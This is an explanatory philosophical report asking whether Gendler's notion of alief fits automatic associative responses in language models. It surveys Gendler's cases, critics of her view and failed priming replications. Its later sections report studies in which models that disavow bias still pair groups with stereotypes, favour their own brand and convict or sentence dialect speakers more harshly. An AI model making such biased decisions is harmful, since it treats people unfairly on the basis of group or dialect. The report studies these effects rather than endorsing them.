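# Whether Gendler's alief is a useful category for automatic associative responses in language models

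## What is alief, and what in a language model might it describe?

Alief is a term for an automatic, habitual reaction that can conflict with what the person believes. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced it in 2008, and philosophers have argued since about whether it names a real kind of mental state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar puzzle because a model can answer a direct question correctly and then produce text that fits the opposite answer. Gendler does not discuss language models, so any step from her human cases to a machine is this report's inference unless a named writer takes it.

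*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walked out to the middle believed that it would hold, since nobody steps onto a platform that high with even a slight doubt about it. But they also felt dizzy and wanted to retreat. In Gendler's terms, they alieved something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

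Gendler first considers an ordinary wooden porch. The sight of solid boards sets off the same movements as the intention to walk across, so nothing looks odd. On the glass walkway, the person sees what looks like the edge of a cliff. That sight causes anxiety and readies the muscles for retreat, and these reactions compete with the movements started by the intention to walk.

The second case is Gendler's own. She flew from Hartford to Baltimore, having left her wallet at home in New Haven, and borrowed cash from a friend when she arrived. While thanking the friend and explaining that she had no wallet, she began searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She believed that the wallet was several hundred miles away, but she alieved, roughly, that here was a bunch of money, that it needed a safe place, and that it was time to reach for the wallet.

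The wallet case looks like the better guide to language models. Nothing frightening happens, and Gendler sees nothing to suggest that the wallet is in her bag. A familiar cue sets off a familiar routine, even though she can state the fact that makes it pointless.

### Gendler's definition

Gendler provisionally defines a paradigmatic alief as "a mental state with associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Features of a person's surroundings, body or mind activate the state, with or without the person's awareness. An alief can be occurrent (currently active) or dispositional (ready to become active).

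"Associatively linked" means that the contents form a cluster and tend to become active together. Gendler uses "content" more loosely than most philosophers do. The content of an alief includes feelings and readiness to act, and it need not be propositional. Propositional content is structured, can be true or false, and can serve as a premise, such as "this bottle holds poison".

The cluster normally has three parts: a representation of some object or situation (R), a feeling (A), and a readiness to move in some way (B). On the Skywalk, R is the look of a cliff, A is fear, and B is readiness to retreat. A visitor can alieve "get off" and still keep walking, though the readiness makes retreat more likely. Gendler allows for less typical aliefs that lack an obvious feeling or a clear readiness to move.

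Either perceiving something or just thinking about it can activate an alief. Gendler remarks that readers who imagine one of her more disgusting examples, a piece of rubber shaped like vomit, probably undergo a mild version of the alief as they read. Words alone can therefore trigger an alief, which matters for language models because their input is often only text.

A person has an occurrent alief with the content R-A-B when some feature of her situation activates, all at once, her dispositions to think R-ish thoughts, feel A and do B. She has the dispositional alief when some possible stimulus would activate them in this way, so someone at home can have a dispositional alief about glass floors. Gendler adds in a footnote that encountering the stimulus must not itself create the disposition.

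A belief-discordant alief is one that conflicts with the subject's beliefs. Gendler thinks aliefs also drive a great deal of behaviour that agrees with belief, as in the porch example, but they are hard to notice in those cases.

She gives alief these features:

- Associative: one content brings up another because a link between them exists, and not because the first is a reason for the second.
- Automatic: the situation sets the reaction off without any decision, and people cannot simply choose which aliefs to have.
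- Arational: alief does not track the evidence as belief does, so learning that a floor is safe may leave the fear in place.
- Shared with animals: nonhuman animals have aliefs too.
- Antecedent: alief comes before belief, desire and imagination, both in a creature's development and in the order of concepts.
- Affect-laden: an alief typically carries a feeling.
- Action-generating: an alief typically readies behaviour directly, without needing a desire to combine with.

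Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, an October draft of the same paper, also called alief "agnostic with respect to its content", but the published list omits this. The phrase probably means that a person can alieve something without taking it to be true. Gendler (2008), in *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, a companion article, defines alief much more loosely, as roughly an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. This definition mentions neither feelings nor muscles, so a machine could meet it far more easily. It could also be too broad, since the knee-jerk reflex is also an innate propensity to respond. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, places alief somewhere between mindless reflex and deliberate action.

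### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, so it can predict how a text will continue. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) gives the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", for which the model outputs "dog" with a probability above 99 per cent.

The units that the model predicts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

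p(next token | all tokens so far; weights)

The software picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into probabilities, and they normally stay the same throughout a conversation. The context is the text the model is working from, which includes any instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written. It grows with every token.

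Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so it changes the probabilities of the final answer. A model that answers immediately still does a lot of computation for each token, but it has no written intermediate steps to draw on.

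Suppose a model has just read a story in which the fox jumps over a lazy cat. A user asks which animal the fox jumped over, and the model answers "cat". The user then asks it to retell the moment in one sentence, and the sentence ends with "dog". The first answer is the model's stated position, which is what it says about a matter when asked directly. The second is an automatic response, an output that the wording or context triggers without written reasoning, whatever kind of state lies behind it. The example is invented, and the best current models would rarely make such a simple mistake, but it resembles the wallet case in that the person or model completes a familiar sequence despite being able to state the fact that should stop it.

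Some of Gendler's definition fits this picture well. Links that training has stored in the weights resemble dispositional aliefs, and their effect in a particular context resembles an occurrent one. Her distinction between readying a movement and carrying it out also has a rough counterpart, since the context can make "dog" more probable even when the software picks "cat". Her footnote about creating the disposition is useful because a prompt containing twenty sentences that pair foxes with dogs may itself have created the link. A slip after such a prompt would be poor evidence of a standing disposition in the weights.

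Other parts of Gendler's account do not apply to language models, which have no muscles or animal ancestry and have not been shown to feel anything. The largest obstacle is that Gendler, in her remarks on the first clause of her definition, describes alief as occurring in the brain of a conscious subject. Taken literally, that excludes every existing language model. A more useful question is whether a model has a state that plays the same functional role.

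### Quasi-belief

Saying that the model believes the animal was a cat raises the same difficulty, because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer several sceptical arguments about the psychology of models, but still find that the data do not settle whether models have beliefs and desires.

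Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute with the term quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, under which a system quasi-believes a claim when an observer with a suitable scheme of interpretation can read its behaviour as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretivism, an older theory in philosophy, uses the same condition to define belief itself. Chalmers uses the condition without committing to the theory, so a quasi-belief may or may not be a genuine belief. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, stresses that this neutrality is deliberate.

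Chalmers admits that quasi-belief requires little. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks quasi-belief requires too little to be of much use, and objects that a single instruction to play a villain can immediately invert a model's quasi-beliefs. On that view, they are predictions about a context, not psychological states.

The objection matters because a belief-discordant alief requires a stable belief to conflict with. If a model's stated positions changed with every prompt, an odd output would be just another change rather than a conflict. But role-play is weak evidence of such instability. An actor who plays a murderer has not changed her mind about murder, and a model that follows an instruction to play a villain can be interpreted as quasi-believing that the user wants a villain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026)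 provides some direct evidence of stability. It examined whether one underlying set of beliefs could account for a model's different outputs. This description predicted the behaviour of highly capable models well, but early models were too incoherent for it to be clearly useful. The tests used single decisions, so they do not show how far the coherence lasts through a long conversation.

"Alief" needs the same reservation when applied to a language model. It can mean a state that functions like an alief, whether or not the state is mental. Chalmers does not extend his notion of quasi-belief to alief, but his reasons for using it seem to apply equally well there.

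A separate problem is that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that this gives the models' behaviour a competing explanation that animal behaviour lacks. A model might write that it would tremble on the Skywalk simply because people write such things, so sentences like this are very weak evidence of alief. A conflict between what a model says and what it then does is better evidence, although a model could in principle imitate that too.

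### Two standards of usefulness

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) says a defender of alief could mean either "robust" aliefs, which would be a previously unrecognised psychological kind, or "deflated" aliefs, which would be states psychology already accepts, grouped under a new name. He doubts that robust aliefs exist, arguing that aliefs with propositional content look like familiar states and aliefs without it explain too little.

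To meet the robust standard, a language model would need internal states that work differently from whatever produces its stated positions, so that a correction could, for example, change one and leave the other untouched. A slip such as "dog" for "cat" does not by itself show this, because a weak quasi-belief, or one that the model fails to draw on at the right moment, could produce the same slip.

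Under the deflated standard, the label only has to help people predict and correct what a model does. Gendler's examples suggest how it might. She mentions that a person can get used to a glass floor by crossing it, which forms new associations, and that closing one's eyes suspends the alief by removing its trigger. If the same holds in the fox story, reminding the model about the cat should do little. Rewording the request so that the model never starts the familiar sentence should work immediately, and fine-tuning on altered versions of the sentence should have a more lasting effect. A developer can check these predictions. But the label also has to be more useful than plainer words such as "habit" and "bias", which might suggest the same remedies.

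A label can meet one of the two standards without the other, since it may guide repairs well without marking out a new kind of state. Albahari (2014) takes a position between them, holding that alief is a real cognitive category but explains less than Gendler thinks. Albahari also holds that cases of conflict may need to be analyzed differently, since someone with a phobia of heights who steps onto a glass platform may not be in the same condition as someone who merely hesitates. Automatic responses in language models could be just as mixed.

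## Why does Gendler separate alief from belief and imagination?

Gendler separates alief from belief and imagination because she thinks that neither a small doubt about the glass nor an imagined fall explains why a visitor trembles on the Skywalk. She considers the ordinary reasons why people act against their beliefs and argues that none of them fits her cases. She then describes several ways in which alief differs from both belief and imagination.

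### The ordinary explanations

People can act against their beliefs because of deception or self-deception, but neither explains the behavior of visitors to the Skywalk. The visitors are not trying to fool anybody, unlike a card player who behaves as if a winning hand were a poor one. Self-deception comes closer, since a parent who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime may present the situation, even to herself, as if she believed the opposite. But she avoids admitting what she believes, while the visitors will readily say that the glass is safe.

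Doubt is harder to rule out as an explanation, since someone who leaves an umbrella at home may hesitate at the door because it could still rain. Gendler replies that the people in her cases don't show the relief of gamblers who got lucky. In one experiment, people threw darts less accurately at photographs of faces they liked, and Gendler remarks that nobody is relieved afterwards that the real person is unhurt. She also says that she would be as certain of crossing a glass bridge safely over a deep chasm as over a five-foot drop. That comparison is less convincing than the darts, because even a tiny doubt would justify more worry about the deeper drop.

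Finally, Gendler rejects forgetting as an explanation. People who hesitate to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan can be thinking, as they hesitate, that the bedpan is sterile. Visitors who had forgotten that the platform was solid would do something far more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler also reports that she was consciously thinking "I left my wallet in New Haven" while she searched for it.

The wallet example is the weakest of these replies because it relies on Gendler's memory of a brief moment. A person can also keep a fact in mind and still fail to use it, which is not quite forgetting.

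### The sugar bottles

Much of Gendler's evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who studied "sympathetic magic" in educated adults. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) found that Americans often react as if contact with an object could permanently transfer its properties, or as if things that look alike must be alike.

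Nemeroff and Rozin describe the first sugar-bottle experiment in a chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, 2000). Each participant watched sugar being poured from a commercial box into two clean, empty bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". The experimenters stirred powder from each bottle into a separate glass of water. Participants rated how willing they were to sip from each glass, then took a sip if they were willing. Many were reluctant to drink from the glass linked to the cyanide label, and the group significantly preferred the other. They admitted that their feelings had no basis, since they knew that both glasses contained only sugar water.

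Imagination could explain this result, since a participant might read the label, imagine that the bottle contains poison, and hesitate for that reason. To rule this out, Gendler uses the notion of acceptance, which she takes from the philosopher David Velleman. Accepting a claim means regarding it as true in some way. Someone who believes a claim accepts it as true of the real world, while someone who imagines it accepts it as true within an imagined scene. Gendler argues that alief involves no acceptance.

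Her main evidence is a follow-up experiment by Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*. The experimenter poured sugar into two bottles, and participants again placed the labels themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and showed a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. The experimenter then used sugar from each bottle to sweeten a separate cup of Kool-Aid. Participants still showed some reluctance to drink from the cup sweetened with the "not poison" sugar, although the effect was weaker than before.

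Gendler finds it implausible that anyone believed the bottle held cyanide. The label also gave participants no reason to imagine cyanide, since it stated that the bottle held none. One could reply that people first imagine the poison and then cancel the thought, but then something they never believed and no longer imagine would have to control their behavior. Gendler thinks it more natural that the word "cyanide" activated the cluster "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", regardless of how participants understood the label as a whole.

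The experiment supports this less firmly than Gendler suggests. She writes of "considerable reluctance", while the abstract by Rozin, Markwith and Ross mentions only "some reluctance". The label also carried a picture of a skull, which looks the same with "not" in front of it. Participants also saw both bottles together. In *Affective reactions and context-dependent processing of negations*, Rubaltelli and Slovic compared items described by their good features with items described as lacking bad ones. People found the second sort less attractive only when they judged the two side by side. Rozin's participants may therefore have simply preferred a reassuring label to an odd one. A version with one bottle and no skull would be a cleaner test.

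Gendler also has a more general argument that does not depend on the experiment. A trigger can activate an association whatever attitude a person takes toward the trigger, even if she has no attitude toward it because she hasn't noticed it. This seems right, since nobody can understand "not poison" without taking in the word "poison". The argument establishes that a response could occur without acceptance, but only experiments can show how often that happens or how strong the response is.

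### Equivalent wording

If associations depend on particular words, changing the words should change the alief, which is why Gendler calls alief "hyperopaque". Philosophers call a context opaque when swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. A man may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, if he does not know that they are the same object. Once he learns that they are, he should believe both, but two descriptions can still prompt different aliefs in someone who knows they are equivalent. A person may be concentrating on the fact that "not poison" and "safe to consume" describe the same substances and still feel uneasy only at "not poison". Someone with a fear of the number 13 may flinch at "13" but not at "7+6".

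Gendler adds a qualification, which she credits to David Chalmers, that two phrases are interchangeable in alief if they have the same associations for the person. A response that stays the same when the wording changes can therefore still be alief, because the new words may have activated the same cluster.

Gendler says that imagination is not hyperopaque. If I know that two descriptions are equivalent and keep that in mind, then in imagining one I also imagine the other. This may be true of what a person imagines, but less obviously true of how vividly she imagines it or how she feels about it. Considered judgements also shift with presentation. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier studies in which people reversed a preference between the same two options when the method of asking changed. Sensitivity to wording is therefore weak evidence of alief unless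 the subject recognises that the two wordings are equivalent, and most people in such studies probably do not notice.

### Habit and evidence

People can imagine almost anything, but they cannot choose their aliefs so freely. Someone can deliberately activate an alief she already has, for example by picturing a cliff, but she cannot simply decide that cliffs will make her feel calm from now on. Her associations depend on her past experience and, Gendler thinks, on that of her ancestors.

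Alief differs from imagination, but not from belief, in that people cannot produce it at will. Gendler finds a difference between alief and belief in the tricks people use to get around this limit. A person who wants to talk herself into a belief has to hide from herself what she is doing. By contrast, someone who sets her watch five minutes fast can remember exactly why she did it, and seeing the later time may still make her hurry.

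Alief and imagination also differ in whether they should agree with belief. There is nothing wrong with believing that a room is safe while imagining that it is on fire. But if someone believes that a floor is safe and keeps alieving danger, Gendler thinks something is wrong, because a person's reactions and beliefs ought to fit together.

Gendler's main contrast between alief and belief is that evidence changes a belief, while an alief usually needs new experience to change. She later made the contrast stronger, and Nagel quotes her as writing that aliefs are "unable to keep pace with variation in the world", while beliefs, apart from errors, respond to how things are.

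Nagel doubts that the division is so neat and cites, among other examples, a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues. Participants received $2,000 in play money and drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave large early wins but lost money overall. Before participants could report any difference between the decks, they began to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones and began to avoid them. Their automatic reactions apparently tracked the facts sooner than their stated opinions did. Other researchers dispute this and argue that participants knew more at that stage than the original questions revealed.

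A second example in Nagel's review is less open to that objection. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio showed white Americans a long stream of words and images that contained hidden pairings of Black people with positive items and white people with negative ones. The participants could not report the pattern afterwards. The usual bias against Black faces disappeared on a test of how quickly they sorted good and bad words after seeing a face, and the effect lasted at least two days. Their answers to questionnaires about race did not change.

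Nagel also describes the reverse pattern. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack paid people to express a view they did not hold. Those paid little moved their stated attitudes towards what they had said, but their automatic attitudes did not change. So each kind of attitude can change without the other, which is better evidence for two kinds of state than Gendler's claim that only one of them changes to match the world. In this study the stated attitudes changed for a poor reason, while in the other study the automatic ones responded to a real pattern in what people had seen.

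Beliefs can also resist evidence, which makes it harder to separate them from aliefs on that basis. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, distinguishes the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to. Gendler could adopt only the second claim and say that a stubborn belief breaks a rule that does not apply to alief. But then an observer who sees only that a response resists evidence cannot tell whether it is a belief or an alief. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that our mental states meet conditions such as sensitivity to evidence only imperfectly, and that philosophers should define belief by its role in action instead. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that people whose actions conflict with their professed beliefs are in between believing and not believing.

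The part of Gendler's argument that remains is that beliefs and aliefs respond to different kinds of input. Telling someone a fact once usually changes a belief but often does little to an alief, which tends to need repeated exposure. The difference is a matter of degree, but researchers can measure it.

### High stakes

The philosopher H. H. Price had described something like these conflicts in a 1969 book. His example is a man who will step into a muddy street, or even into traffic, to avoid walking under a ladder, and who feels uneasy if he cannot avoid it. But if he is about to miss a train, he walks under the ladder and feels no qualms. Price called this a "half-belief", a state that resembles belief in some situations but that the person drops in others, although the evidence has not changed.

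Gendler accepts this account of the ladder but not of her own cases. She imagines having to cross a transparent walkway over a chasm 1,000 feet deep to catch a train. She doubts she could do it without closing her eyes. If her child were in danger on the other side, she thinks she would cross with her eyes open but still shudder. Raising the stakes changes what she does without removing the alief.

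Gendler's prediction is about herself, and an experiment could show that other people differ. Rozin and colleagues (2007) provide the closest evidence. Their questionnaires asked about a laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day. Some people rated how unpleasant it would be to wear, and others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it. Among students surveyed in January 1994, 18 per cent of those giving ratings showed no aversion, compared with 52 per cent of those asked about money. Among volunteers from a Philadelphia jury pool, the figures were 17 and 66 per cent.

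The same thing happened in all eight comparisons between ratings and money, with an average difference of 24 percentage points. Thirty-two students answered both ways, two months apart, about two sweaters each. In 20 of their 64 pairs of answers, exactly one answer showed indifference, and in 19 of those it was the answer about money.

These results appear to favour Price, but they are not decisive. Many people seem to drop the reaction once money is involved, but the money was hypothetical, and a person may find a sweater unpleasant without thinking the unpleasantness worth a dollar. About a third of the jurors were still willing to pay something. The study measured whether people would let the reaction guide a decision, whereas Gendler claims that the hesitation continues even when they overrule it. To test her claim, an experimenter would have to raise the stakes and measure the choice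 and the hesitation separately.

### The priming studies

Gendler says that psychological experiments on automatic behaviour were central to convincing her that alief matters. Many of them come from John Bargh and colleagues, who used priming, in which a word or image is supposed to influence what a person does next without the person realising it. In a 1996 study, three groups of participants made sentences out of scrambled words. One group's words included terms connected with rudeness, such as "intrude", another's included terms connected with politeness, and the third group's were neutral. Participants then had to find the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone else for up to ten minutes. Most of the "rude" group interrupted, compared with fewer than half of the neutral group and almost none of the "polite" group. The three groups rated the experimenter as equally polite, which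 Gendler takes as a sign that the words had affected behaviour without changing anyone's conscious judgement.

In another experiment, participants who had unscrambled words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "wrinkle", reportedly walked more slowly to the lift afterwards. Gendler proposes that they alieved something like "Old. Tired.", since it would be absurd to say that they suddenly believed they were old. She allows that single results might have other explanations, but considers the general phenomenon "established beyond any reasonable doubt".

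Later replications did not support that confidence. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and the words about old age had no effect. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the people running the sessions expected it, which suggests that the experimenters may have produced the original result unintentionally. In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment that Gendler cites as the origin of the scrambled-sentence technique. The original experiment reported that unscrambling hostile sentences made people judge an ambiguous character as more hostile, but across more than twenty laboratories the effect was close to zero.

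A related study by Lawrence Williams and Bargh reported that people who handled something warm became more generous. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* describes three attempts to repeat it, with 861 participants in total, none of which found the effect. Gendler does not cite the warmth study, but she relies on other work by the same two psychologists. These failures mean that nobody should rest a theory of mind on the walking study or on similar studies that nobody has successfully repeated, though they do not prove that primes never influence behaviour.

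According to notes by shizhenxie (2024) on *Alief and explanation* (2013), an article by the philosopher G. Hubbs, Gendler's cases fall into three groups. In some, habit overrides memory, as with the wallet. In others, appearance overrides evidence, as on the Skywalk. The rest are priming cases. Hubbs thinks ordinary concepts can explain all three groups without alief, but the grouping is useful even to someone who disagrees, because only the priming cases depend on the doubtful experiments.

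The Skywalk and wallet examples do not depend on laboratory evidence. The disgust experiments do, and they are better supported than the priming studies, though still open to criticism. In *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007) raise methodological problems with a study in which people recoiled from fudge shaped like dog faeces, but still accept that the fudge provokes significant disgust.

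Losing the priming evidence does more damage to Gendler's claim that alief also governs much of the behaviour that agrees with belief. Priming seemed to reveal influences that people neither notice nor resist. Without it, most of the remaining evidence comes from cases where people can feel their alief and belief conflict.

### Four tests

Each of Gendler's four surviving arguments suggests a test that could apply to a person, an animal or a machine, though she does not present them as tests. All four tests require a conflict to begin with, so the experimenter must first establish what the subject believes, or at least what position it states.

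| Question | What the experimenter does | What alief predicts | What else could produce that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response survive negation? | Presents the trigger with a clear denial, such as "not poison" | The response continues | The subject misread the denial, or found it suspicious |
| Does it change under equivalent wording? | Replaces the trigger with a phrase that the subject agrees is equivalent | The response weakens or disappears | The new phrase makes the task easier in some other way |
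| Does it resist evidence? | Supplies a correction and checks that the stated position reflects it | The response continues until repeated experience changes it | A stubborn belief conflicts with what the subject says |
| Does it persist when much depends on it? | Makes a mistake costly and measures hesitation as well as the final choice | Some pull towards the response remains | The subject did not take the stakes seriously |

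No single row is enough to separate alief from belief, because stubborn beliefs also resist evidence and ordinary judgements can shift with wording. The rows are more informative together. A half-belief should disappear when the stakes are high, and a belief should not normally depend on which of two phrases the subject hears if the subject accepts that they mean the same thing.

In the example of the fox and the lazy cat, the earlier predictions about rewording, reminders and fine-tuning cover the tests of wording and evidence. To test negation, the experimenter could add "the animal was not a dog" to the story and check whether "dog" still appears in the retelling.

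The test of stakes is the hardest to apply to language models. A person on a glass bridge can see the drop, but a model usually gets information about the stakes only through more text, and that text may change the answer just by making the prompt resemble an evaluation. The experimenter would need a control prompt of similar length and tone in which nothing important depends on the answer. She should also check the probabilities behind the answer, since a model that writes "cat" while "dog" remains unusually probable would be the closest parallel to a visitor who shudders on the bridge but keeps walking.

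## Do models respond automatically against what they say, and does reasoning overrule it?

Testing a model for alief starts with finding a case in which its automatic responses conflict with its stated positions. The most studied cases involve social stereotypes, because developers train models not to endorse them and psychologists already had a test that researchers could adapt. In that test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words or faces as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Many people sort faster when men share a key with career words, and women with family words, than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists usually interpret this difference as a sign of an automatic association, which a person may have even if she sincerely believes in equality.

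### Word associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, three standard tests of explicit bias, and it showed little or none. Some questions in such tests ask, for example, which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough to keep their job, without giving the information needed to answer. On one test, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98 per cent of the questions that could not be answered from the text.

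The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. The prompt contains two names or groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words, and the model has to write one of the two names after each word. If half the words fit a stereotype of women and half fit a stereotype of men, the score is:

bias = (stereotypically female words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (stereotypically male words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

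A score of 1 means the answer matches the stereotype completely, and 0 means it shows no bias either way. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another answer, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found consistent bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more of it.

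In one version of a second test, which measured decisions, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. When GPT-4 did both tests in a single prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each additional point in the word association score. Part of that link may come from the design, because the decisions closely mirror the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and the model's first answer becomes part of the context for its second.

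A model can pass tests of explicit bias and still make unfair decisions. Its word associations, however, may not conflict with anything it says. A visitor on the Skywalk believes the glass is safe but reacts as if it were dangerous. GPT-4 rejects the claim that women are bad at managing people and pairs "wedding" with "Julia", but a person could consistently do both. The decisions come closer to conflicting with what the model says, since a model that rates women equally as managers has no reason to keep choosing Ben.

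Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who co-created the IAT, describes a sharper contrast in the Social Science Space interview *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026). Her group asked chatbots to match their own names and a competitor's with good and bad words. The chatbots gave themselves the good words and the competitor the bad ones. But when asked whether it is all right for people to favour themselves, they condemned it. Banaji calls this "LLM hypocrisy".

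The bias appeared on the public websites but disappeared when her group used the same models through the API. A student traced the difference to a line in the website's hidden instructions, which told the model that it was ChatGPT. Adding the line brought the bias back, and when the researchers told models that they were a rival product, the models favoured the rival.

A small cue that sets off a whole pattern of response fits alief well. But the model's stated position here is a principle about how people should behave. Someone who disapproves of favouritism but still favours her friends is failing to live up to a value, which can happen without alief.

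### Dialect

Both of these tests name the groups or products that the model has to compare. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, avoided this by varying only how a person writes. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some of the texts formed pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a sentence like "A person who says this tends to be" and looked at how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective they could then average this quantity over the texts:

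log [ p(adjective | text in African American English) ÷ p(adjective | text in standard English) ]

A positive result means the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. For GPT-4, the top five adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

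The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

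This is stronger evidence of an automatic response than the word lists provide, because the prompt never mentions race and the probabilities cover what the model might write as well as what it would actually write. But the two questions are not quite the same, since a model could rate African Americans highly as a group and still give low ratings to anyone who writes informally. Hofmann and colleagues checked for a general bias against dialects and against departures from standard English, and found that neither could adequately explain the result.

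In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than Hofmann's on the same paired tweets. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated the tweets separately, standard English did better on nearly every trait, but many of the differences were small. The gap for "determination", for example, was below 0.2 standard deviations. The largest gaps were on articulation (about 0.6 to 0.7), incoherence and lack of sophistication, the traits closest to a judgement about the writing itself.

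Showing a model both tweets at once increased the bias, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. The labels somewhat reduced bias in DeepSeek and Llama when they rated tweets separately, but made DeepSeek and the GPT model more biased in side-by-side comparisons. If models were fair whenever the subject was explicit, the labels should have reduced bias there too. The researchers see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the contradiction is only partial, because labelling a tweet's dialect is different from asking what African Americans are like. Still, it suggests that the contrast between open fairness and hidden bias is less sharp than the earlier results implied.

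### Semantic leakage

Alief is hard to study through stereotypes because developers train models so heavily on how to talk about them. Semantic leakage is a similar effect on neutral subjects. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) use the term when a word in the prompt unduly influences what the model writes. Asked to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who likes koalas, it said his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves.

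The researchers wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that left out the extra word. They measured how often the model's completion was closer in meaning to that word, such as "koalas", when the prompt contained it than when it did not. Without leakage, this should happen about half the time. Across 13 models the rate ranged from 61 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions leaked more than the versions that were only pretrained.

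The idioms are the most alief-like examples. One prompt described a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak and stayed home the next day because she had hurt a part of her body. GPT-4o completed it with "ankle". The literal meaning of "feet" apparently affected the answer even though the idiom isn't about feet, much as the word "cyanide" may have affected people who read "not sodium cyanide".

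Gonen and colleagues did not ask the models whether people who like yellow tend to drive buses. The models would surely have said no, but the study contains no stated position for the completions to contradict. Readers also expect neighbouring sentences to be related, and a person completing the koala sentence might make the same joke. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) raises the related possibility that leakage helps a text stay coherent. A fairer test would ask for a prediction, such as the man's most likely job, and reward accuracy.

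### What "fast" can mean

Automatic responses in people are usually quick and take little effort. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is completing a familiar phrase or solving an equation, so the time it takes to produce a word is almost no help in telling whether the response was automatic. The model's probabilities are more informative. For example, "dog" may stay unusually probable even though the model writes "cat". Written reasoning is more clearly comparable to slow thought, because it gives the model more computation before it answers.

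Even without reasoning, though, an answer can involve a series of responses that influence each other. In the word association test, the model writes a long list, and each pairing becomes part of the context for the next. Once GPT-4 has written "white" after three pleasant words and "black" after an unpleasant one, it will probably continue the pattern. Its perfect score on that list may partly reflect its own earlier answers. Asking about each word in a separate conversation would show how much of the bias remains.

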